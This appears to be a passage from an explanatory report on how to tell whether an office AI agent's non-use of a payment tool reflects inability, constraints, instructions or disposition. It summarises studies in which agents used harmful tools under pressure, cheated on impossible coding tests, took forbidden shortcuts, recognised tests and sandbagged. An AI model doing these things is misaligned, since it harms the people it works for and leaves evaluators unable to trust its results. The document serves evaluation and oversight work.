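As the last column shows, o4-mini's rate under pressure rose from 15.8% to 59.3% when the researchers gave the harmful tool a harmless name. The tool's function and the warning about its consequences did not change. Much of o4-mini's restraint had therefore depended on the tool's name. An office agent that avoids a tool called "transfer company funds" might readily use the same tool if it were called "settle invoice".

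Knowing the rule did not stop the models from using the harmful tool either. When Sehwag and colleagues asked the models whether they were allowed to use it, more than 99% of the answers were "no."

### Why pressure worked in one study and stakes did not in the other

Urgent messages had a large effect in *PropensityBench*, but critical stakes had none in *Instrumental Choices*. The most likely explanation for this apparent disagreement is what happened when the agent tried to do the right thing. In *PropensityBench*, Sehwag and colleagues deliberately made the safe tool return an error on every call, and they told the agent that the system was at fault, not the agent. The harmful tool was therefore the only way to finish. It was also less work, because only the safe tool needed information that the agent had to collect first.

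*Instrumental Choices* raised the stakes while the official route still worked. Telling an agent that a task is critical gives it more reason to finish, but no more reason to take the shortcut if the official route works just as well. If the official route fails, any extra reason to finish is also a reason to take the shortcut.

This explanation fits both sets of results, but neither study tested it. A test would need four conditions, combining an open or blocked official route with ordinary or critical stakes. *Instrumental Choices* has all but the one with a blocked route and critical stakes. In *PropensityBench*, the safe tool seems to have failed even in the runs without pressure, so there is no condition with an open route.

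In *PropensityBench*, an agent had 12 turns in a run without pressure messages but up to 156 in a run with all of them, and a single harmful call at any point counted. Some of the increase in harmful tool use under pressure may therefore reflect the extra opportunities. A rough calculation suggests that this matters more for some models than for others. If o4-mini had kept to its no-pressure rate of 7.8% in each of 13 independent rounds, it would have used the harmful tool in 65% of scenarios. The actual figure was 15.8%, so its increase does not show that the messages had any effect. The same calculation gives 39% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, but it reached 77.8%, so the number of rounds alone cannot explain its increase.

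Repeated failures, rather than the pressure messages, may have led agents in *PropensityBench* to abandon the safe tool. Failed calls to that tool could pile up while the messages arrived, so the study cannot separate the effects of the two. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) gave models coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. Of the pressures they tried, only telling the model that its earlier attempts had failed raised the rate of cheating.

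### Instructions as a reason not to act

An instruction can almost completely stop an agent from using a capability it still has. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) uses coding tasks whose tests contradict the written specification, so a program can pass every test only by cheating. With either of the two loosest of four prompts, GPT-5 and o3 cheated in more than 85% of runs. With the strictest prompt, GPT-5 cheated in 1% and o3 in 33%. Someone who had seen GPT-5 only under the strictest prompt might have wrongly concluded that it was unable to cheat.

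Agents are also more likely to hold back if they have an acceptable way to leave a task unfinished. A follow-up to *Instrumental Choices* tested the two Gemini models on the three tasks with the most shortcuts, again with the official route blocked. The models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. A reminder of the policy reduced this to 4 of 18, as did stating the specific rule in the prompt. Letting the agent report the obstacle, and counting the report as a completed task, had the same effect. These figures are rough, with 18 runs per condition, but the drop was similar each time.

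A teammate's example can work in the same way as an instruction. Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026), in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, put 1,260 agents into teams of three, gave them impossible coding tasks and told each one that its three previous attempts had failed. Every team also had a fourth member that the researchers controlled. When this teammate said nothing, agents using DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated 78% of the time. The rate was 98% when the teammate wrote that it had cheated, and 45% when it wrote that it had left the faulty test failing and explained why.

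For other models, the teammate made no difference to whether they cheated. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in all of its 180 runs, usually before the teammate had written anything. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in 180 runs each, although more than 90% of the agents that received a message read it. Their zero count is much more informative than the office agent's, because they had a strong reason to cheat, no honest way to succeed, and in a third of the runs a message telling them how a colleague had cheated. Cheating on these tasks also takes less skill than solving an ordinary one. The Claude models almost certainly could have cheated, so their record shows a disposition not to.

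### Whether it matters that someone is watching

An agent might leave a capability unused because it has read that someone is checking. So far, there is little evidence that this effect is large. In *Instrumental Choices*, agents took the shortcut about as often with monitoring (6 of 210 runs) as without it (4 of 210), though the rate without monitoring was already so low that monitoring could hardly have reduced it. Ozer and Nti found that a note announcing an audit of the agent's file changes had only weak effects.

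Ozer and colleagues told half of their teams that a human auditor would read the team chat. Cheating was 3 to 8 percentage points lower in those teams, depending on what the teammate said. The researchers had not planned this comparison as a main test, and the notice concerned the chat and not the code, so the difference is at most weak evidence that the notice reduced cheating. Unexpectedly, agents that knew about the auditor were also more likely to break a rule against discussing their tasks in the chat (6.3% of cases compared with 3.2%). Most of these messages pointed out the faulty test. Perhaps the agents treated the auditor as someone who could help.

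An agent may also hold back because it has noticed signs that it is being tested. Models are good at recognising tests when asked to. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models a mixture of transcripts from tests and from real use. Each model rated a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model did best in each of the three commercial families.

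Models seldom mention unprompted that they are being tested. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found a signal inside each of six open models that distinguished test questions from ordinary conversation, but at least 93.9% of each model's answers to test questions contained no sign that it had noticed. *Instrumental Choices* reports 11 clear mentions of being tested in 1,680 runs. Given what Heidari and colleagues found, that count is weak evidence of how many agents had recognised the test. Models also differ in how often they mention it. According to Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 5 mentions being evaluated significantly more than the company's earlier models did.

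Li and colleagues measured whether models recognise a test, not whether they act differently because of it. But they cite several experiments in which researchers altered a model's internal signal for being tested and its behaviour on safety questions changed. If a model behaves well only because it has recognised the test, the result makes it look more restrained than it is.

The effect could also go the other way. Li and colleagues point out that a model may behave badly in a test because it has worked out that nothing real is at stake. Baek, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, suggest that some models misbehave because they have picked up what safety researchers hope to find. They also found that models told they were in real use still classified between 15% and 55% of conversations as tests. A company therefore cannot rule out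 this explanation just by adding "this is not a test" to the instructions.

### Whether artificial pressure reveals anything about ordinary use

The rate of harmful tool use in *PropensityBench* is a poor guide to ordinary office work because its scenarios are extreme. An office assistant is unlikely to receive twelve messages in a row from increasingly senior and desperate executives while its only permitted tool is broken. Under pressure, the models in that study used the harmful tool in 46.9% of scenarios on average. In the more realistic *Instrumental Choices*, agents took the shortcut in 5.1% of all runs. The two studies also differ in their models, tasks and scoring, and neither rate predicts how often an office agent would do the same.

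But the company wants to explain a month without payments, not forecast future ones. For that, the difference in use between two conditions matters more than the rate in either one. If an agent leaves a tool alone while it has another way to finish the task, but uses it as soon as that way is blocked, neither inability nor a technical constraint can explain the earlier non-use. This holds even if the block was artificial, just as Tolman and Honzik's maze was an artificial setting for rats.

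A test that uses artificial pressure provides weaker evidence when the agent does nothing than when it acts. The agent may have recognised the test or taken the strange messages for attempted fraud, so its refusal to pay is little evidence of how it would treat a believable request.

The most effective change in *Instrumental Choices*, making the official route fail, was also the most ordinary. Official routes often fail in offices because a server is down or the person who approves requests is on holiday. A test can reproduce such a failure without threats or dramatic language.

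### What if the employees stopped paying?

If the employees left all 200 invoices to the agent, it would have more chances to pay, but this wouldn't give it any more reason to do so as long as forwarding an invoice counted as finishing the task. After another month without payments, the company could lower its upper bound from 4.9% to 1.5%, but it still wouldn't know what the agent does when forwarding fails.

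To change the agent's reasons, the company has to attach a consequence to late payment, such as treating a task as failed if the supplier has not received the money by the due date. The agent must also be able to find out that payment will be late. If the harness clears its memory after each task and no message mentions an unpaid supplier, the agent will go on forwarding invoices as before. An automatic reply from the accounts department saying that nobody will process invoices before the due date would be enough to inform it.

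The company can try this with 60 invoices from a test supplier and an account that holds very little money. It lets forwarding work as usual for 30 invoices chosen at random and sends the automatic reply for the other 30. Everything else stays the same, including any instruction to leave payments to staff.

| Payments while forwarding works | Payments once forwarding fails | Most likely explanation |
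|---|---|---|
| None | Several | The agent had no reason to pay before |
| None | None until the company withdraws the instruction | The instruction held it back |
| None | None, even without the instruction | Inability, a technical constraint or a trained reluctance |
| Several | Several | The test differs from the original month in some way that matters |

A single correct payment would show that nothing makes every payment fail. Showing that the failed forwarding caused the change would take more payments. If forwarding made no difference and the agent made four payments, all four would fall among the 30 invoices with the automatic reply about 5.6% of the time. With five payments the figure is 2.6%, so the company should want at least five.

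The company should also decide beforehand what else the agent may do, such as write to a manager, ask the supplier for more time or report that it cannot finish. In *Instrumental Choices*, accepting such a report as a completed task was one of the changes that reduced shortcuts from 13 to 4 in 18 runs. If the office agent can always hand the problem to a manager, it may never pay a bill, and the conclusion in the third row of the table would then be wrong. To rule this out, the company can add a version of the test in which the manager replies that the agent should deal with the invoice itself.

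If the agent does start making payments once forwarding fails, the company will know that the month without payments depended on the accounts department answering its mail. The company should then set a spending limit before that department closes for the holidays.

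## Testing whether a technical constraint exists

If the office agent makes no payments even after forwarding fails and the company withdraws its instruction, the agent may be unable to pay, something may be blocking it, or its training may have made it avoid paying. The company can check for a block separately, because a technical constraint is part of how the system is set up. An engineer can look up whether the bank accepts the agent's calls, or send one to find out, without waiting for the agent to try. Reid and colleagues call such tests "assurance activities", which check whether the controls around an agent work, not whether the agent is reliable.

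### What would stop a payment

People call many different things constraints. A simple way to sort them is to work out what would happen if the model wrote a call to pay an invoice, whatever it has done in the past.

| Barrier | What it rests on | What happens if the model writes the call |
|---|---|---|
| No tool | The harness has no function for making payments | The harness returns an error |
| No credential | The bank's check on who is calling | The bank rejects the call |
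| Permission refused | The bank's list of what this agent may do | The bank rejects the call |
| Network rule | The operating system or network equipment | The call never reaches the bank |
| Required human approval | Software that holds the call, and a person's decision | The call waits, and goes ahead if the person approves |
| Written instruction | The model's compliance | The payment goes through |
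| Trained refusal | The model's training | The payment goes through |

A payment will fail, whatever the model writes, if the agent lacks the necessary tool, permission, network connection or credential (a password or digital key that identifies who is making the request). Instructions and training only make the model less likely to request the payment, so they give no protection if the agent later chooses to request it.

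The documentation for two widely used coding agents also distinguishes an agent's instructions and intentions from the limits enforced on it. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, permission rules are "enforced by Claude Code, not by the model", whereas written instructions affect what Claude tries to do but not what the software allows. OpenAI's *Sandbox* describes the restricted environment in which Codex runs commands, and contrasts trusting an agent's intentions with trusting enforced limits. In the cloud version of Codex, for example, the set-up phase can use the network to install software, but the agent then works offline by default.

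Human approval is only partly a technical constraint. The software can hold a call until somebody responds, but that person decides how to respond, and Reid and colleagues warn that reviewers who face many requests may start to approve them by habit. Users can also remove the requirement. When a Claude Code user approves a command and chooses not to be asked again, the software can save that choice for future sessions. If the approval rule exists only in a policy document, as it did in AgentRelBench, the software does not hold the call.

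Technical constraints also differ in how many parts of a system have to work for them to hold. According to a University of Vermont guide for staff and students, Claude Code's own process checks the permission rules, while the core of the operating system enforces the sandbox's limits. Anthropic warns that a rule against a particular command is not a security boundary around the program that the command runs, and recommends the sandbox where a limit has to be firm. A refusal by the bank depends even less on the company's software, because it would still hold if the harness had a fault.

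### Reading the settings

The easiest check is to read the configuration. For the office agent, this means the tool list, the credentials, the permissions the bank has recorded, the network rules and the approval settings.

Settings are easy to misread because rules interact. In Claude Code, a rule that denies a broad group of commands blocks all of them, including any that another rule specifically allows. Someone who found only the permissive rule would think the agent could run a command that the software blocks. Someone could also think a tool is blocked when it is available, because a deny rule that misspells the tool's name may match nothing. Claude Code warns about many such errors at startup, but users can miss the warning. A single setting can also override other restrictions, as Codex's full-access mode does by removing the sandbox's limits on files and the network.

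So the company also needs to see what happens to an actual payment call.

### The same payment with the constraint on and off

With permission from the finance department and the bank, an engineer prepares a small payment to an account that the company owns. The engineer sends the payment call through the office agent's harness using the agent's credentials, because an employee's login would test the employee's permissions. Telling the agent to pay would make the result depend on the model's choices too, so if no payment followed, the engineer would not know whether the model or the system was responsible.

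Suppose the call fails. The engineer has to find out why, because calls fail for many reasons that have nothing to do with a constraint. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *HINTBench*, offer a useful way to classify the failures. They collected 596 records of agents at work, averaging 24 steps each, to test whether AI models can find the step at which an agent went wrong. One of their five categories, "capability constraint", covers agents that attempt something their tools, inputs or permissions do not support. (The name refers to what the system around the model supports, so it is closer to a technical constraint than to a capability.)

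Wang and colleagues divide this category in two. In a "capability misjudgment", the agent assumes it has access that it lacks, as when an agent with a read-only account calls a tool for editing documents. In an "invalid tool call", the agent names a tool that does not exist or fills in the details wrongly, such as writing "next Friday evening" where a calendar tool needs a numerical date. If the engineer's call fails because of a badly formatted account number, the failure shows nothing about the agent's permissions.

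A timeout also doesn't show whether a technical constraint exists. HINTBench puts mistakes about timeouts in a separate category, for agents that lose track of what has and has not happened. After a timeout, the money may already have left the account, so the engineer should check the bank statement before trying again, or the company may pay twice.

The engineer then lifts the constraint by asking the bank to grant the permission, and sends exactly the same call again. If the payment now succeeds, the account number was fine and the tool works. The first call could still have failed because of an outage that ended before the second. To guard against this, the engineer restores the constraint and sends the call a third time, expecting another refusal.

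Three calls are not quite enough to rule out luck. Suppose that there is no constraint and that random faults make a share f of all calls fail, independently of one another. The chance of seeing a failure, a success and a failure in that order is:

P(fail, succeed, fail) = f²(1 − f)

The chance that random faults produce the expected pattern is highest when f is two thirds, at 4/27, or about 15%. If the engineer repeats all three calls, the chance of getting that pattern both times is at most 2.2%. An error message from the bank that names the missing permission is even stronger evidence, because a random fault is very unlikely to produce one.

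If the call still fails after the bank grants the permission, there may be another constraint, such as a company network rule that blocks the bank's address. The engineer can lift every known constraint, confirm that the payment goes through, and then restore the constraints one at a time, lifting each again before restoring the next. Any constraint that stops the payment in this test is enough to block it by itself.

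A software rule normally treats identical calls alike, so a handful of attempts is enough to test it. A person who approves payments may be less consistent. If the company mixes 20 improper test requests with ordinary ones and the approver rejects all 20, the rate of wrongful approvals could still be as high as 14%, according to the formula for zero events. The test should also include a request that nobody responds to, since the harness might let a call through when the request times out.

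#### Other routes to the same result

Even if the bank refuses every call from the payment tool, the agent may have another permitted tool that can move money. Reid and colleagues use "action space" for everything an agent can reach, including its tools, permissions and the systems it can interact with. The company should list everything in the agent's action space, mark whatever can lead to a payment, and repeat the test for each marked item. The list should include any other agent that can pay bills and that the office agent can send requests to.

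Before testing, the company has to decide which result it cares about. Forwarding an invoice to the accounts department can also lead to a payment, but an employee there decides whether to make it. If the company wants to know whether money can leave its account without a person deciding to send it, forwarding does not count.

The list can quickly become outdated, because an agent's action space can grow while it is running. In Claude Code, a change to the permission rules takes effect with the agent's next tool call, even in the middle of a task. The company should repeat the test whenever someone changes the tools, credentials, permissions, network rules or approval settings. Running it automatically every night would also catch changes that nobody reported.

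### A log with refusals and a log without attempts

A constraint sometimes leaves traces in the activity log. If the log contained six payment calls, each followed by a message from the bank that this agent may not make payments, the company would know that the agent had tried to pay and would have good evidence of a constraint at those six moments.

A log with no attempts to use a capability looks the same whether or not a constraint exists, so it is not evidence of one. For example, a log will show no payment attempts if the agent is free to pay but never tries, or if it has no payment tool to call. If a Claude Code user denies a whole tool, the software removes it from what the model receives, so the log will normally show no attempts to use it. If the user denies only certain uses, the model still receives the tool and the software blocks those calls when the model makes them, so the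 log can show blocked attempts.

An agent's log may also contain no refused calls because the agent took the constraint into account. In HINTBench's example of the read-only account, the agent overlooked the limit on its permissions. A more careful agent would have read the account settings and never called the editing tool, so its log would have shown no trace of the limit.

When a log does contain failed calls, a person should read them, because AI models are not yet reliable at this kind of sorting. For HINTBench, Wang and colleagues asked models to find each risky step and assign it to one of the five categories. For "capability constraint" steps, GPT-5.5 found the step and chose the right category 26% of the time, and missed the step 46% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did slightly better, with 31% right and 38% missed. A refused payment should be easier to find because the bank's response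 includes the refusal, whereas errors in HINTBench can occur partway through a long task without an explicit signal. HINTBench's results can't be used to estimate how often agents run into such limits in ordinary work, because the researchers deliberately inserted the errors into most of the records.

### How cloud providers treat unused permissions

Cloud-computing companies treat a permission as working even if nobody uses it. They report unused permissions to their customers and recommend removing them, because an intruder who takes over an account gets all of its permissions, including those its owner never used.

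Google Cloud's *Overview of role recommendations* describes a system that compares the permissions a user or program holds with those it used in the last 90 days, and may then suggest removing the surplus. Customers can choose to get suggestions for a project after 30 or 60 days of data, but Google Cloud warns that these may be less accurate. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, also looks back 90 days in its Security Hub service, and customers cannot change that period. AWS's *Understanding unused access findings in Security Hub* explains that the service rechecks its findings every 24 hours and closes a finding if someone starts using the permission. "Unused" therefore describes the last 90 days, not a lasting property of the permission.

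Unused permissions are common. Microsoft's *2024 State of Multicloud Security Report* (2024) found that the users and programs in its customers' clouds had used only 2% of the 51,000 permissions granted to them in 2023. Microsoft considered half of the 51,000 high-risk. Help Net Security's *One stolen credential is all it takes to compromise everything* (2026) reports that the security company Palo Alto Networks later analyzed more than 680,000 cloud accounts and roles and found that 99% had excessive permissions, including some unused for at least 60 days. That figure includes every account or role with any excess permissions, so it does not mean that 99% of permissions were unnecessary.

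The pattern also appears in ordinary business software. Cyera's *96% of Enterprise Permissions Go Unused* (2026) covers 2.4 million workers and 3.6 billion permissions over 90 days. The 96% is more striking because a permission counted as used if the worker exercised it even once, according to Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026), which describes the same research. Someone who may read 500 sales records and opens one of them has, by this measure, used that permission in full. Both companies sell products for controlling access, so they have an interest in alarming figures, but their result is close to Microsoft's.

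Much of this non-use seems to occur because workers had no occasion to use their permissions. In most of the applications, only about 4 in 100 workers did anything during the 90 days, and they used 17% of their permissions. If active and inactive workers held similar numbers of permissions, about 97% of the unused ones belonged to the inactive workers. Cyera warns that AI agents will use the access that people leave alone, but this is a forecast, since the study's figures describe how employees behaved.

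Cloud providers can be confident that an unused permission is available because they have a list of the permissions they granted. From the usage record alone, they could tell only that nobody had used it. A company that has only its office agent's activity log has no such list, so it has to read the agent's settings.

Even a provider's list can be incomplete. Google Cloud cautions that its recommendations consider only its main permission system, not other access controls that may apply to the same data. A permission on the list may therefore fail, and the only way to be sure is to try it. The attempt will appear in the usage data, since Google Cloud counts a permission as used even when someone only tests for it. The office company should label its test payments so that nobody mistakes them for payments by the agent.

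Usage records can also make a blocked action look permitted. AWS's "last accessed" data includes failed attempts, so a recent date does not show that the permission works. Customers have to check a separate log to see whether AWS accepted or refused a request. An action's absence from the data does not prove a constraint either, because the account may lack permission for it or AWS may not track it.

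Cyera and Google Cloud disagree about how well past non-use predicts future need. Cyera claims that companies can remove unused access "without anyone noticing". Google Cloud is more careful, and uses a machine-learning model to identify permissions that someone will probably need despite not having used them recently, for example because people who do similar work use them. A permission for closing the annual accounts could easily go unused for 90 days and still be essential. The office agent's 30-day period is even shorter, and may not include a quarterly tax bill.

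If the company does not want its agent to make payments, it should follow the providers' advice and remove the permission. But it should run the paired test first, while the settings are still as they were during the month, because afterwards a refusal would show only that the removal had worked.

### Four results of the payment test

The office company sends its test payment under the settings that applied during the 30 days, and then again with all known constraints lifted. There are four possible results.

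| Under the month's settings | With constraints lifted | What it says about the month without payments |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | Succeeds | No payment by this route could have gone through |
| Succeeds | Succeeds | Nothing blocked this route, so the explanation lies elsewhere |
| Refused | Refused | Nothing yet; the call may contain an error, or another constraint may exist |
| Succeeds | Refused | The route was open; the later refusal comes from a fault or from the change of settings |

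The constraint does not explain the office agent's whole month, even if a test produces a refusal followed by a success. The payment tool was on the model's list for every task, and the log contains no refused calls. The bank would have stopped a payment, but the agent never got that far. Something else must explain why it did not try, unless the model had read in a message or the tool's description that payments would fail.

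The clean bank statement is no evidence about the agent, because the bank would have refused any payment. The activity log still puts an upper bound of 4.9% on the agent's rate of attempted payments. If the company later gives the agent access to the bank, it will have only that figure to rely on.

If both payments succeed, the company can rule out technical constraints for this route. The agent had 60 occasions and an open route to the bank, so the remaining explanations are that it lacks the ability, had no reason to pay, or was following an instruction or its training. The test payments do not distinguish between these explanations, because the engineer, not the model, wrote the call.

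Refusals in both halves of the test do not show that a constraint exists, because a misspelt payee would produce the same result. The engineer cannot know what caused the refusals until they have made the payment succeed at least once.

The test covers only the routes, amounts and payees that the engineer tried. Suppose the bank lets the agent pay up to $500 without further checks, and most of the invoices are for thousands. A $1 test payment will succeed, although the bank would have refused most of the invoices. The bank may also refuse a payment to a new test supplier but accept one to a supplier the company has paid for years. The company should choose test payments that resemble the 60 invoices, including the largest.

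One successful payment would disprove the claim that the agent's system cannot make payments, but refusals cannot fully prove it, because the company may have left a route off its list. If the bank refuses payments through the payment tool and two other routes, the company can report that those three routes were refused under the settings in force that day.

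## Testing the capability directly

Even if the engineer's test payments succeed under the month's settings, the company still has to find out whether the model can make a payment itself. The quickest test, which takes a few minutes, is to give the office agent an invoice from the test supplier and tell it to pay. If it pays the right amount to the right account, the claim that it can't pay is false.

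Waiting for the agent to pay unprompted could take far longer. If it has two occasions to pay each day and does so 0.1% of the time, the first payment would take 500 days on average. If it pays only when told to, an unprompted payment would never come.

A failure in a direct test is harder to interpret than a success, because either the agent or the test may be at fault. Testers therefore work mostly on removing causes of failure other than a lack of capability. Researchers call this elicitation, which means using instructions, tools, repeated attempts or further training to get a system to show the most it can do.

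*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) counts a success as showing a capability only if the prompt did not supply that capability. For example, a model doesn't show that it can translate French words if the prompt contains a French dictionary. Similarly, the company should give the agent an invoice, not a finished tool call to copy.

A single correct payment does not show that the agent can pay reliably. If the agent correctly pays 20 varied invoices out of 20, we can be 95% confident that its success rate is at least 86%, using the formula for zero events with errors as the events.

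### From asking to training

The company can start with the cheapest step and go on to the next only if the agent keeps failing.

| Step | What the company does | Reason for failure that it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | Withdraws any rule against payments and tells the agent to pay a test invoice | No occasion, no reason to pay, a standing instruction |
| Repair | Reads the failed attempts and fixes whatever got in the way | Faulty tools, an unclear task, a missing document |
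| Repeat | Gives the agent many attempts on varied invoices | Bad luck |
| Improve the software | Tries better prompts, more tools and ways for the agent to check its work | A harness that wastes the model's ability |
| Train | Trains the model on examples of correct payments | A trained reluctance, an unfamiliar format, some deliberate underperformance |

An agent that declines to make a payment has not failed at the task, so the company should count refusals separately from errors. This distinction decides the result of one of the biology tests in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report on its new model. The test has 60 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory knowledge, and OpenAI compares the score with an expert level of 80%. GPT-6 Astra scored 63%, but it had declined to answer many of the questions fully. When OpenAI counted all of those as correct,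 the score rose to 90%. The model's real ability lies somewhere between the two figures, since it might have got some of the declined questions wrong.

A developer can avoid this uncertainty by testing a "helpful-only" version of the model, which hasn't been trained to refuse. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* mentions this as one way to keep tests from underestimating a model. The office company probably can't get such a version, but it can make the request as ordinary and as clearly authorised as possible, for instance by including written permission from the finance director in the agent's instructions.

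A faulty test can hide a model's failure to attempt a task. AISI found an example when it reviewed 6,390 transcripts of its own cybersecurity tests, in which nine models released between February 2024 and May 2025 had each made ten attempts at each of 71 hacking puzzles. About 30% of one model's transcripts were around 800 messages long, and 95% of the model's messages in those transcripts were some version of an apology for not complying. It usually typed the apology into the tool for submitting answers, which it used 60,000 times in 710 attempts. Anyone who looked only at the scores would have seen a long series of wrong answers. AISI concluded that it couldn't say whether the model was able to solve the puzzles it had not attempted.

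Other models started work and then gave up. They said the task was impossible, asked the user for help or told the user what to do next. Three of them failed to call a tool in more than a quarter of their messages, although the test depended on tools. AISI thinks different prompts might have led to more tool calls, but its review did not establish which problems they would have fixed.

If the office agent fails, someone should read the whole attempt before concluding that it can't make payments. The agent may have prepared a correct payment and then stopped to ask for a confirmation that nobody gave.

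**Repeating.** If the chance of success on one attempt is p, and the attempts are independent, then:

P(at least one success in k attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

AISI counted a puzzle as solved if a model solved it in any of its ten attempts. A puzzle that a model solves on 10% of attempts has a 65% chance of being counted as solved. If the model solves it on 1% of attempts, the chance is about 10%. An evaluator needs 29 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success from a model that succeeds on 10% of attempts.

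Repeating a test helps if the agent failed by chance, but not if the same cause is present in every attempt. AISI's apologising model hardly ran any commands on seven of ten puzzles that no model had solved, so it would probably have kept apologising in another ten identical attempts. The company should vary the invoices and the wording of the request between attempts.

One success in ten attempts matters more for some tasks than others. A hacker who can keep trying needs to break in only once. A company that asks its agent to pay ten invoices needs all ten payments to be correct. If an agent gets each payment right with probability p, independently of the others, its chance of getting all k right is p^k, which is only 35% for ten payments at a 90% success rate. An agent that succeeds once in ten attempts can therefore be dangerous as an attacker but too unreliable for bookkeeping.

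**Improving the software.** AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists the usual methods. Evaluators write prompts that encourage the model to plan, give it a command line or internet access, have it produce several answers and choose the best, guide it through rounds of revision, or have several copies criticise one another's work. AISI cites research in which such methods improved performance about as much as training with five to twenty times more computation. Its checklist asks researchers to set a proper baseline, run a pilot study and fix glaring failures. Its researchers also report methods that did not help, so that colleagues don't repeat them.

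An early measurement gave a lower estimate. In 2024, METR ran a series of agents on 195 fairly easy tasks. An agent that used a simple harness and GPT-4 as it was before OpenAI trained it to follow instructions succeeded 5% of the time. With the version of GPT-4 that OpenAI released in June 2023, the same harness reached 30%. METR then spent considerable effort on better prompts and tools, and trained a second model to choose the best of eight possible actions at each step. This raised the rate to 38%, a gain so small that it could have been due to chance. METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to improve an agent dramatically once its developer has trained it well, but expected that substantial improvement was still possible.

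In 2024, METR found that its agents had stopped improving by 500,000 tokens per task. That finding does not carry over to newer models, which were still solving more cyber tasks at 50 million tokens in AISI's 2026 study of token budgets. METR also found that two open-source agents did noticeably worse than its own simple agent, although all three used the same model, so an evaluator can still lose performance just by choosing the wrong harness.

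### Why training is the last step

Further training is expensive, and many companies can't train the model they use. But in some of the hardest cases, it has recovered more hidden ability than any other method.

Researchers can measure how well elicitation works by deliberately hiding a capability and then trying to recover it. Greenblatt and colleagues trained several small models to do a task well if the prompt contained a password and poorly otherwise. They then trained the locked models on correct examples without the password. For tasks with long answers, such as writing a program, one example was often enough to restore most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred, perhaps because a single-letter answer gives the model so little to learn from. Training on one kind of problem also tended to unlock performance on others, even some behind a different password.

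This result resembles that of Tolman's rats, which needed only one or two meals to start running the maze well. A model can hardly learn to program from one example, so it must have had the ability already. More examples make it harder to tell whether the training uncovered a skill or taught it. To reduce this doubt, the company could train its model on a few invoices from some suppliers and test it on invoices from others.

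Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues (2025), in *The Elicitation Game*, compared training with two less resource-intensive approaches, prompting and steering. Steering changes the model's internal signals while it runs but not its permanent settings. They tested password-locked models and a tougher kind made with circuit-breaking, a training method that disrupts a model's internal processing of certain requests. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the ability of both kinds, but steering did not. On coding tasks, only training recovered the ability of the circuit-broken models. The paper recommends training wherever possible and reports signs that combining methods works better than using one.

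A later study, *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026), complicates that advice. It used the same two kinds of model, each before and after training to follow instructions. The table gives each method's accuracy.

| Method | Locked, before | Locked, after | Circuit-broken, before | Circuit-broken, after |
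|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 57.8% | 51.4% | 26.8% | 28.1% |
| Writing the start of the answer for the model | 57.0% | 50.3% | 60.8% | 25.4% |
| Training the whole model | 28.2% | 17.8% | 58.4% | 29.4% |
| Training a small set of added parameters | 39.2% | 21.5% | 55.2% | 34.0% |
| Training a few selected parts | 52.3% | 51.6% | 57.1% | 39.2% |

On both locked models, five examples in the prompt did much better than the two ordinary kinds of training. A likely reason is that these researchers used few training examples, sometimes only four, whereas Greenblatt and colleagues had needed hundreds for multiple-choice questions. Ordinary training was also inconsistent. For one locked model, the results of repeated whole-model training runs had a standard deviation of 17 percentage points.

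The last row of the table shows Niyigaba and colleagues' own method. A language model contains many attention heads, small components that pass information between the words of a text. The researchers recorded which heads were active together when a model answered honestly and when it underperformed, picked out the heads whose connections had weakened most, and trained only those. This method did best of the five on two of the four models. But it needs an honest run for comparison, and an evaluator who could get one might not need the method.

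They also tested models that had only been told to answer badly. On a general knowledge test, Llama 3.3 70B scored 16.5% under that instruction, 20% with five examples in the prompt and 74% after light training. Qwen3 32B did better with the examples (73%) than after the same kind of training (57%). An evaluator who tries only one method may therefore miss most of what a model can do, and it's hard to know beforehand which method will fall short.

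### When to stop

Once the agent genuinely succeeds, the company can stop testing whether it can do the task at all. If the agent keeps failing, the company could go on trying forever, because Greenblatt and colleagues are right that some hard-to-find prompt might still work. The company should therefore write down a stopping rule before it starts testing.

A sensible rule is to test as far as anyone who will have access to the agent could go. AISI does something similar in its elicitation work, where it considers different malicious users' skill, knowledge of the subject and computing budget. In the office, employees and suppliers can write messages to the agent, and the company may improve the harness next year, but nobody is going to retrain the model, so the company can stop after the fourth step. A developer that lets people download a model has to include the fifth, because anyone who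 downloads it can train it.

Stopping would be premature while each improvement still brings the agent a little closer to succeeding. For example, the agent might go from choosing the wrong supplier to choosing the right one but mistyping the reference. If it makes the same error after ten different improvements, further effort will probably add little.

### Failing on purpose

A model might also fail a test deliberately. This is called sandbagging, a term from sport for playing below one's ability to gain an advantage later. Sandbagging is less visible than a refusal because the model appears to be trying.

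Models can underperform on request. When OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to do so on multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. On a set of software tasks, only GPT-6 Astra managed to underperform when told to.

There is less evidence that models sandbag without being told to. Niyigaba and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which models did so in controlled settings, and *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy research institute IAPS, describes the evidence that this already happens as growing. According to the news site Transformer, Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, is very worried that GPT-6 Astra is underperforming on safety tasks it dislikes. Williams is well placed to notice this, but his concern is a suspicion and is not based on a measurement.

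#### How well evaluators can detect it

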